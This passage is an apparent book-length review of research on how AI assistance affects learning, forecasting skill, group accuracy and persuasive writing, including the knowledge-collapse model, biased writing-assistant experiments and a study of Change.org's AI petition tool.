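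AI can also help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to study algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

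The tutor in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial also gave hints, but its users did no better on the test than students who had practised without AI. This result may differ from Pardos and Bhandari's partly because the students without AI in the Turkish trial still had their textbooks and notes, while the people without hints in Pardos and Bhandari's study had no help.

This explanation is only a guess, because the two trials also differ in their participants, topics and hints. Together they are evidence against the claim that AI help always harms learning, but they do not show that giving hints instead of answers is enough to improve learning.

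### A model of collapsing knowledge

None of these experiments can show what happens if most people rely on machines for decades. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explores this question with a formal model of a community in which each person makes two estimates. One concerns general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds behave, and the other concerns the person's own situation, such as how much risk they can afford to take. Each estimate counts as correct if it is close enough to the truth.

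The model depends on three main assumptions. The first is that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. For example, knowing how much risk one can take is no use to someone who doesn't understand shares. The second is that people who learn about their own situation also produce a little general knowledge, which the community pools and passes on, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to study. The third is that AI gives advice about a person's situation but adds nothing to general knowledge.

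Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, measured as *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the community's estimate. Each person chooses an amount of effort *e*, at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains. In slightly simplified notation, that point satisfies

e^(α − 1) = k × G(X) × g(Y)

The left side is the burden of a little extra effort, and α sets how steeply that burden rises. On the right, k is a constant and G(X) is the chance that the general estimate is close enough. Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own situation, including the AI's advice. The last term, g(Y), is the improvement from a little more precision. It shrinks as Y grows, because someone with a good estimate gains little from refining it. Better AI therefore reduces effort, and more general knowledge increases it.

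The world also changes, so old knowledge becomes less useful. If D is the variance that these changes add in each period, and L is the precision that everyone's learning adds, the next period's stock is

next X = 1 / ( 1/(X + L) + D )

Suppose X is 4, learning adds 1 and D is 0.05. Precision rises to 5, so the variance falls to 0.20. Change in the world then raises the variance to 0.25, so the stock returns to 4 and the community keeps pace. If AI halves people's effort, learning adds only 0.5 and the stock falls to about 3.7. If effort then stayed at half its old level, the stock would settle at about 2.9. But lower general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people study even less and the stock falls further.

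Whether this decline can reinforce itself until nothing is left depends on the *elasticity* of effort, which is 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 4 means that a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 4%. In the model, an elasticity of 4 is the threshold between cases where the decline can go that far and cases where it can't.

To see why, suppose the stock of knowledge, X, is very small. The amount lost to change in each period is roughly D × X², so halving the stock cuts the loss to a quarter. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X. If the elasticity is 2, halving the stock halves effort, so learning falls by less than the loss does and the stock grows back. If the elasticity is 6, halving the stock cuts effort to an eighth, so learning falls by more than the loss does and the stock shrinks towards zero.

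When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can still sustain that knowledge, provided the AI is not too accurate. The more accurate the AI, the more general knowledge the community must start with. Past a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much the community had at the start. The AI's personal advice is then worthless, because nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

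When the elasticity is below 4, the community avoids this trap, but better AI still reduces its general knowledge. Under a further technical assumption, more accurate AI may help people up to a point, beyond which it makes them worse off. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the paper, concludes that a government could suspend the use of such AI until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limit its accuracy. That would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, including medical advice, to prevent a danger that the model shows to be possible but does not show to be likely.

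The dividing line of 4 comes from the equations, not from data on how people behave. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply. Professional standards, curiosity and institutional duties may keep them from doing so. Medical schools, for example, require years of study however good the software is. The results on fractions and code show that people learn less when AI does the work, but they do not measure how much people reduce their effort as AI gets more accurate.

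Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap. Real communities include older people who learned before the machines arrived and can teach younger ones, and people who enjoy learning for its own sake. Robbins argues that including them would change the conclusions about stability. People who study for pleasure are a more lasting protection than older teachers, who might only delay a decline because eventually they too will have grown up with AI.

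Acemoglu and colleagues' model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which fits forecasting badly. Bridgewater's forecasting system, for example, looks up base rates and gathers evidence about the world, which count as general knowledge in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI does produce general knowledge. In that version, some knowledge survives even if people stop learning, but the Stone Center says public knowledge still erodes unless AI contributes very strongly.

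Each person in the model lives for one period, makes one decision about effort and has no skill to carry into the next, so the model does not describe individuals losing skill. It explains how a sensible choice for each person could leave everyone with less shared knowledge. The best evidence that this is happening comes from websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that links Stack Overflow's declining activity to people asking AI instead.

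### From fractions to forecasts and arguments

None of these experiments tested forecasting or persuasion. The finding most likely to apply to them is that people who are given answers during practice learn less than people who work them out, which should hold for any skill that improves with practice. The size of the effect does not carry over, because practice works differently for each skill.

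Someone practising fractions finds out immediately whether an answer is right, but a forecaster may wait months, and you can't tell much from one result about whether a 70% forecast was good. An hour of forecasting without a machine therefore probably teaches much less than an hour of fractions, so a beginner who uses a machine for that hour may lose little. The loss might become clear only after years in which the person didn't make their own forecasts or compare them with the results, and no experiment here lasted nearly that long.

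The programming study is relevant to a narrower part of forecasting, which is reviewing a machine's forecasts. A reviewer has to notice if the machine used the wrong base rate or counted the same news twice, much as a programmer has to find a mistake in code they did not write. Programmers who had used AI were furthest behind in debugging. For trainee forecasters, this is a better reason for concern than the results on fractions.

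The colonoscopy studies are the closest match for experts who start using machines late in their careers, as superforecasters now can, but their results conflict on whether doctors became worse at finding growths unaided. Spotting a growth on a moving image also depends on constant attention, whereas a forecaster can stop, reread the evidence and try again. A decline in doctors' ability to spot growths would therefore not imply a decline in forecasting skill.

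The reading experiment is the most relevant to persuasion, because persuading anyone involves working out what an opponent would say. Each question presented two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and asked how one writer would respond to the other. People who had used the chatbot for only five such questions then did 13 percentage points worse without it. However, they only had to choose the right response from four options. Nobody in these experiments had to write an argument for a particular listener, which is harder.

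People also get far more everyday practice at persuasion than at fractions or code. Someone who lets a chatbot write every complaint to the landlord still has to argue with colleagues, children and friends. That may preserve their ability to argue face to face, but it gives them little practice at writing a long argument, which is the task people are most likely to give to a machine.

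## What is lost and gained when people take their forecasts from machines

The clearest gain is accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about the end of 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group had a chatbot running GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a chatbot running an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

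On average, people with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the bad assistant made errors 28% smaller. Yet the bad assistant forecast poorly when the researchers asked it for its own forecasts. It overestimated the migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

Part of this is explained by a question about the total computing power of the Bitcoin network. Some people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, which is a far smaller number. The bad assistant led people to give much higher figures, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one. The researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this comparison is less reliable than the first.

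It is unclear why even a bad adviser improved people's forecasts by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. Another possibility is that someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day benefits from any figure of roughly the right size, even the bad assistant's, which was 46% too high. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the control group's chatbot neither discussed forecasts nor supplied them. It also had no group without a chatbot.

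Machine forecasters have improved a great deal since 2023, so what people add to them matters more now. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study in which teams of three forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with or without AI. Ming then grouped the participants who had AI by how they had used it.

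| Forecasters | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly accepted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

People who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had said 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. According to Ming, they used the model to support their reasoning rather than challenge it. But the nine people may have formed only three teams, and people chose their own way of working. Those who reasoned with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well anyway. The study is a reason to run a larger trial, which Ming is preparing.

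### After the assistant is gone

Neither study tested people again without the assistant, and no published experiment seems to have done so for forecasts of world events. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) says that evidence on deskilling in decision-making is at an early stage and that how to measure deskilling is an open question. To test for deskilling in forecasting, researchers could give a machine to some people, chosen at random, for a year, take it away, and then score everyone on the same new questions.

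In the nearest experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged how likely the cells were to be cancerous. They practised with feedback, then with an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test alone. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and so were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its verdicts.

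The novices were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their first answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate at telling the cells apart, so the cautious group's extra gain came mainly from learning to be less sure.

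A person who is right 70% of the time should not sound as confident as a machine that is nearly always right. The same problem could arise in forecasting. Bridgewater's correction for hedging, for example, turns a 70% forecast into 81%, and someone who copied that boldness without doing the research would become overconfident. This is a guess, though, because people judging cells see hundreds of examples in one sitting and forecasters do not. The cell experiment also had no group that practised without AI, so it compares ways of showing a machine's answers but doesn't test whether seeing them helps.

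### What making a forecast does for the forecaster

Making a forecast may be valuable in itself, even if a machine's forecast is better. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares forecasting to writing an essay. Someone who has a chatbot write one may get an excellent essay but misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He makes a similar case for scenario planning, in which experts and decision-makers work through several possible futures together.

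A hospital board preparing for winter might replace its scenario exercise with a machine's forecast, such as a 20% chance of a severe flu season. The exercise might have revealed that the finance director assumes agency nurses will be available, while the head of nursing knows that every other hospital will want them too. A forecast of flu cases would not reveal that disagreement. The board could avoid this loss by holding the exercise anyway, with the forecast as its starting point. Many boards never held such exercises, and for them the forecast is simply extra information.

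Harford supports scenario exercises with reasoning and experience, but psychologists have tested forecasting tournaments in an experiment. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes how Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes recruited people for a tournament and randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group that did not. One question asked whether President Trump would announce, in his first 100 days, that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. According to Good Judgment's summary, people who "actively engaged" in forecasting ended the two-year tournament with more moderate political attitudes than non-forecasters, and also attributed more moderate attitudes to the other side.

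The published summaries give the direction of these differences but no effect size, so we can't tell whether forecasters changed a little or a lot. The differences may also reflect who stayed "actively engaged". If people with fixed opinions grew bored and dropped out, the remaining forecasters would look more moderate even if forecasting had changed nobody's views.

Whether reading a machine's forecast would have the same effect depends on why tournaments work. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), proposes that people moderate their views by thinking critically about their own beliefs. In a tournament, a person who is sure that a tariff will be ruinous has to define "ruinous" in measurable terms, put a probability on it and later find out how accurate they were. Harford adds that people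 often discover how little they understand when they have to explain how something works, such as a flush lavatory or a health-care law. A follow-up project funded by the John Templeton Foundation set out to test three likely causes: accountability, feedback on performance and dealing with opponents' perspectives.

A machine's forecast can show readers their opponents' perspectives, since many systems list reasons on both sides. But it does not make readers accountable for anything, and any feedback is about the machine's accuracy, not theirs. A reader who sees that a tariff has a 10% chance of causing a recession may well become less pessimistic about it. But that reader has accepted the estimate without working it out, and may be just as certain as before about the next question.

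Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The closest study is an undergraduate thesis supervised by Tetlock and a colleague, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023). It analysed 518 people who made forecasts and then read the forecasts and reasoning of five supposed teammates, who either largely agreed with one another or differed. Reading varied views did not make people more accurate than reading similar ones, or warmer towards political opponents. People who had read similar views rated conservatives more warmly. Everyone had already made their own forecasts, and the whole session was meant to take at most 90 minutes, so the study is weak evidence of what years of reading machine forecasts would do. But it is some reason to doubt that reading other people's reasons is enough to produce the tournament effect.

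### When everyone asks similar machines

What is good for each forecaster can be bad for a group, because averaging works only when people make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers each estimate how many people will attend a festival, and each is typically wrong by 10,000. If *k* advisers have the same typical error *s*, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

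s × √( (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k )

This assumes that none of them is systematically too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the average of three is typically wrong by about 5,800. If *r* is 0.77, the average is typically wrong by about 9,200, so the second and third advisers add little. Adding a thousand more would reduce the error only to about 8,800.

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions that had already been settled. It is the average correlation between the errors of any two models, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Spiro calculates that consulting all three is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula above gives about 1.2.

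The correlation exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would be wrong in the same direction almost every time. If half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. The human range comes from earlier research and may have been measured differently. The models were also old and could not search for news, which would have given them different evidence.

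Later studies still find that models resemble one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace. It ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other.

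Disagreement helps because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If one model says 60%, another says 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is ten points from the average of 70%, so subtracting 0.01 gives 0.09, the squared error of the 70% forecast. Disagreement is useful only if it does not come with much larger errors, so adding a model that guesses at random would not help.

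Discussion between models also seems to help only when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models read one another's forecasts and then revised their own. This reduced error by about 4% when three different models had the same information, but three copies of one model did not improve. The gain is small, and it was not statistically significant when the different models each had different information.

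Errors that models share damage human judgement only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for the models' influence on crowd forecasts for 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After adjusting for movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant influence (p = 0.36), although the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those the models would have produced by the following February.

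This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Its follow-up readings began in February 2023, when few forecasters can have been using chatbots routinely, and it measured the influence of models released later. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and as a crowd they were far more accurate than the models at that time, so they had little reason to copy them.

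Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 between their biases across five topics. Five topics are too few to establish much, but models trained on human writing would plausibly inherit human biases. If so, someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion might get their own bias back from a source that sounds impartial.

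Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment offers more direct evidence that errors can pass to people. The researchers measured the error of each group's median forecast as well as individual errors. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the bad assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast was much worse, with an error of 0.28 compared with 0.15. The control group's wild guesses presumably fell on both sides of the truth, whereas the bad assistant moved many people in the same direction. The median forecast of the group with the good assistant had an error of 0.11, so sharing an assistant did no harm when the assistant was good. With the Bitcoin question included, the group with the bad assistant had the most accurate median forecast, so this result also needs replicating.

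A group can avoid some of the danger by collecting people's forecasts before they see the machine's. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), showing the human median to GPT-4 and Claude 2 made the models' forecasts 17–28% more accurate, but averaging the separate human and machine forecasts worked better. Those are older models. If a newer one is much more accurate than the people in the group, its forecast should get most of the weight in the average, and including the human forecasts will help less.

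### Forecasts that change the outcome

A widely shared forecast may also change the event it describes, an effect called reflexivity. Gardner gives the example of a stock market crash due on Friday. If only one person knows, she can sell on Thursday and buy back cheaply after the crash. If everyone has the same forecast, everyone tries to sell on Thursday, so the crash comes early. People who foresee that sell on Wednesday, others sell on Tuesday, and the market crashes on Monday.

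In this example, the forecast gets the day wrong but correctly predicts the fall. Sharing it mainly removes the chance to profit from knowing first. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such profits are possible while few people have forecasts that good, and Gardner's argument implies that the profits will shrink as more people get such forecasts.

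In other cases, sharing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of a traffic jam on a holiday morning if nobody publishes a forecast. The higher the published chance, the more drivers stay away, so that

actual chance of a jam = 0.9 − 0.8 × published chance

If the forecaster publishes 90%, the actual chance falls to 18%. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 18%, drivers come back and the chance rises to about 76%. Only a forecast of 50% remains right after people read it. Even a forecaster with complete knowledge of traffic would keep getting it wrong without knowing how drivers respond to the forecast.

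Sometimes more than one forecast would be right. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers expect it to survive, but a 90% chance if they expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. If everyone believes the machine, it could publish either 5% or 90% and be perfectly calibrated, but the customers would much prefer it to publish 5%.

Forecasting tournaments rarely face this problem, because most of their questions concern events the forecasters cannot affect. Gardner describes superforecasters as detached observers for this reason. A strong tournament record therefore does not show how accurate a machine would be once millions of people acted on its forecasts. Accuracy may also be the wrong aim, since a famine warning will turn out to be false if it leads people to send food in time.

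### Prediction as a form of power

If a forecast can affect whether a bank survives, whoever publishes it has power over the bank. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her book *Prophecy*, that predictions about people are often attempts to control them. In Warburton's interview with her, *The best books on Prophecy*, she calls predictions "veiled commands". Someone who says there will be no jobs for computer scientists is telling students not to study computer science, and a company that says everyone will soon use its product is telling people to buy it.

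This is a useful warning about forecasts from people with something to sell, and it also identifies a risk in delegating forecasts to machines. A student who works out the job prospects herself has to consider who is hiring and why, and will probably notice that some of the gloomiest forecasts come from companies selling the technology. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets a number from a system that such a company may have built. Harford makes a similar point about forecasting systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. Neither he nor Véliz offers evidence that any company has yet skewed its machine's forecasts in its own favour.

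Véliz's broader claim is harder to defend. She writes that when predictions about people become more accurate, "it is not because we are discovering their future" but because someone is determining what they will do. Her extreme example is that it's easy to predict where people will be tomorrow if they are in jail. But between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus's bots almost caught up with professional forecasters on questions about events that neither group controlled. The bots improved because they got better at finding and weighing evidence.

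Her claim fits better where the forecaster also makes the decision. A lender that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An employer that rejects applicants because a machine predicts they will fail never sees how they would have done, so nothing corrects the machine. Both are forecasts about particular people by organisations with power over them. Evidence about such forecasts should not count as evidence about asking a machine to predict next year's inflation, or the reverse.

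Attempts to use prediction as a weapon sometimes fail. Véliz recalls that Muhammad Ali predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier in 1971 to intimidate him. She says this made Frazier fight harder, and he won. People can defy a forecast if they treat it as a claim somebody has made for a reason, but they are less likely to defy it if they accept forecasts without thinking.

Véliz's remedy is scepticism, since predictions about society lose much of their power if people don't believe them. But scepticism about every prediction would also weaken warnings about epidemics and wars. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of her book in The Philosopher, objects that conservationists and people trying to stop the bombing of civilians also have good reason to care about possible futures and worldly power. Véliz accepts that a prediction can be a warning or an honest estimate,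 so readers need some judgement of their own to tell one kind from another.

### The parts of the skill most at risk

Finding a base rate and updating on new evidence are the easiest of the six parts of forecasting described earlier to hand over safely, because both follow rules that people can relearn quickly. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in such rules made people more accurate in geopolitical tournaments. After five years of letting a machine look up base rates, a person could probably recover the habit in an afternoon.

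Giving up the gathering of evidence is riskier, because forecasters learn about the subject as they do it, and an hour's course would not replace that knowledge. An analyst who has read about a country's army every week may notice that the machine has treated a routine exercise as a mobilisation. Without that reading, the analyst would have nothing to compare the machine's forecasts with.

The skills most at risk are probably committing to a number and learning from the result. A machine's record shows how far to trust the machine, but people can learn how far to trust their own hunches only by recording and scoring their own forecasts. That knowledge is slow to rebuild. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that it often takes 100 or more judgements just to estimate how badly calibrated someone is. It also cites experiments in which learning the outcomes did not by itself improve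 people's calibration, and successful training has usually added expert instruction and personal feedback. Keeping score is therefore necessary for this learning but may not be enough, and forecasters who stop may lose less than they expect.

Most people have never checked their forecasts against what happened, so a commentator who used to say "quite possible" and now quotes a machine's 56% has lost no skill at calibration, and the audience is better informed. The people with most to lose are trainee analysts and others whose job will be to decide when to overrule the machine. If they see its forecast before making their own, they will start that job without knowing how often they are right when they disagree with it.

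## What is lost and gained when machines make people's arguments for them

Someone who lets a machine help write a letter to the council adopts the machine's reasons and signs them, whereas someone who copies a machine's forecast adopts only a number. Listeners in the persuasion experiments could tell that somebody was arguing with them, but a writing assistant's arguments are harder to notice because they appear in the writer's own text.

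### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Earlier research had suggested that a biased writing assistant could affect people's reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether one could also change opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favourable to social media for some writers and unfavourable for others.

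Independent judges labelled each sentence, and writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Haste explains some of this, since the effect was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But few people let the assistant do all the writing. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

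In a survey at the end of the session, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far the other way. Both effects were small, around 0.2 standard deviations, and the survey cannot show how long they lasted. Only 10% of writers who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

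A follow-up with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same effect on other subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, writers moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and so did those who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the suggestions as ordinary text moved people less than writing with the assistant did, so the arguments themselves explain only part of the shift.

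Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not help, but Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved the effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that people in a conversation know which arguments are the machine's, while a writer who has just put an argument in their own words may see nothing to resist.

### From having ideas to judging them

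*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens while people write with a similar one-sided assistant. The researchers had 19 people use one to write about social media, then interviewed each person while playing back a recording of the session.

Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say. Here a suggestion appeared within about two seconds of a pause and cut the search short. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." People decided whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought, and their standard for accepting it was low. One accepted sentences because they did not contradict what he or she had planned to say. Writers then added examples from their own lives, which made the point feel like theirs although the machine had chosen it. Even some who disagreed wrote about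 the machine's subject in order to rebut it.

The participants mostly felt in control, since they could reject or rewrite anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of covering that topic, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in words they had typed unaided. These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever was already on the page, so someone writing about loneliness would have received more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the experiment assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people writing alone, and those with the favourable one wrote more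 about global connections.

Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, largely because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that opinions change through self-persuasion, in which people find arguments more convincing when they have made or developed them themselves. Merely reading the suggestions had a weaker effect, which fits this idea, but their study was not designed to test it. All these assistants also had instructions to take one side. An assistant without such instructions still suggests some ideas rather than others, but it would presumably change people's opinions less.

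### What readers infer about the writer

Text written with AI can also misrepresent a writer whose opinion has not changed. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK for their views on political proposals. Each person rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write its own version, which the person edited until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved.

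| Readers' impression | Change with AI help (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the assisted writers were better educated and richer. The changes were about half as large when the AI worked from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

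Writers welcomed the idea of seeming clearer and mostly disliked that of seeming more extreme. Yet they edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In a second study, some writers read in a pop-up message that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often than the others and liked the AI's text just as much.

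The qualities writers want in AI drafts seem to come with ones they don't want. When Röttger and colleagues had software choose the draft that best kept the writer's apparent position, this more than halved the extremity the AI added. But it also made people sound less confident, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%.

"Distortion" may be too harsh a word for some of this. The researchers compared the AI's paragraph with the writer's own, which may itself misrepresent the writer's opinion. In about a third of cases, writers said they preferred the AI's version because it reflected their opinion better. That could be true for someone who holds a firm view but writes hesitantly.

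AI can also make people sound more neutral. Leibo, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues' writers had already stated a position for the AI to argue, whereas an assistant helping with an open question may drift towards the middle, though this is a guess. Leibo and colleagues also gave models essays from 2021 and asked them only to correct the grammar, but the models still changed the meaning significantly.

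Röttger and colleagues measured 7,996 new readers' opinions before and after they read a paragraph, and the AI versions shifted those opinions slightly further than the human ones, by 1.4 points. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed little. The researchers take this as a sign that the distortion itself persuades. But AI changed weak writing most, so the most distorted cases were probably also those with the worst human paragraphs, which AI would have outperformed by more even if distortion had no effect.

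In another test, readers received 20p and could give some of it to a paragraph's author, who would get three times that amount and could send some back. Readers gave 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

### One and a half million petitions

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied what happened when Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in 2023. The tool drafts a petition from a user's brief description of a cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October. Australians got it eleven weeks later, which created a natural experiment.

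The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. They compared how petitions changed in each country, because a direct comparison could have been misleading if Australians had always written shorter petitions. If the typical American petition grew by 60 words while the typical Australian one grew by 6, the researchers would attribute 54 words of the growth to the tool. This method is valid only if the countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had before it arrived.

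Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49%, and made the text one and a half school grades harder to read. Plain verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The petitions' content also became more alike, with a similarity score (where 1 means identical) rising 23%, from 0.24 to about 0.30. People who rated a sample of petitions judged those written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, each by nearly a standard deviation.

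Yet the petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 1.3, so the tool may have had no effect. It did not help petitions reach ten signatures either. Both are modest measures of success, but most petitions fall short of them, and only 39% reached ten signatures.

The average covers everyone who had access to the tool, and the researchers estimate that people used it for just over half of the petitions. A gain of 1.3 points across all petitions would mean a gain of about 2.5 points for those written with the tool. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

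The number of people starting petitions did not change, which counts against the idea that an influx of weaker writers hid a benefit. Corpus and colleagues also looked at 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer, and the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. This drop does not show that AI did harm, because second petitions tended to do worse whether or not the writer had the tool, and the odds fell furthest among people who had it both times.

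One of the three explanations Corpus and colleagues offer is that the tool improved the style but not the substance. Titles became less specific, and a draft based on a short description will leave out anything the writer did not mention, such as the date of the last accident at a crossing. A neighbour might notice that omission, though a rater who lives elsewhere would not.

Another possible explanation is that readers suspected AI and trusted the petition less. The researchers have doubts about this, because Change.org gave readers no sign at the time that petitions might be machine-written. Suspicion could well matter more now that people know AI's writing style.

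Their third explanation is that petitioners felt less committed. A petition depends heavily on its author sharing it elsewhere, and someone who produced one in two minutes may be less willing to pester friends about it. This is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they had no data on who shared what.

The wording may also never have mattered much. Before the tool arrived, longer and better-written petitions attracted more support, but perhaps only because the most committed campaigners wrote them. The tool would then have improved the writing in petitions from less committed campaigners, which would explain why good writing became a weaker predictor of success after the launch, even if AI reduced nobody's commitment. Competition could have had a similar effect. If people sign only a limited number of petitions, improving all of them won't gain the average petition more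 signatures.

### Whose argument it is

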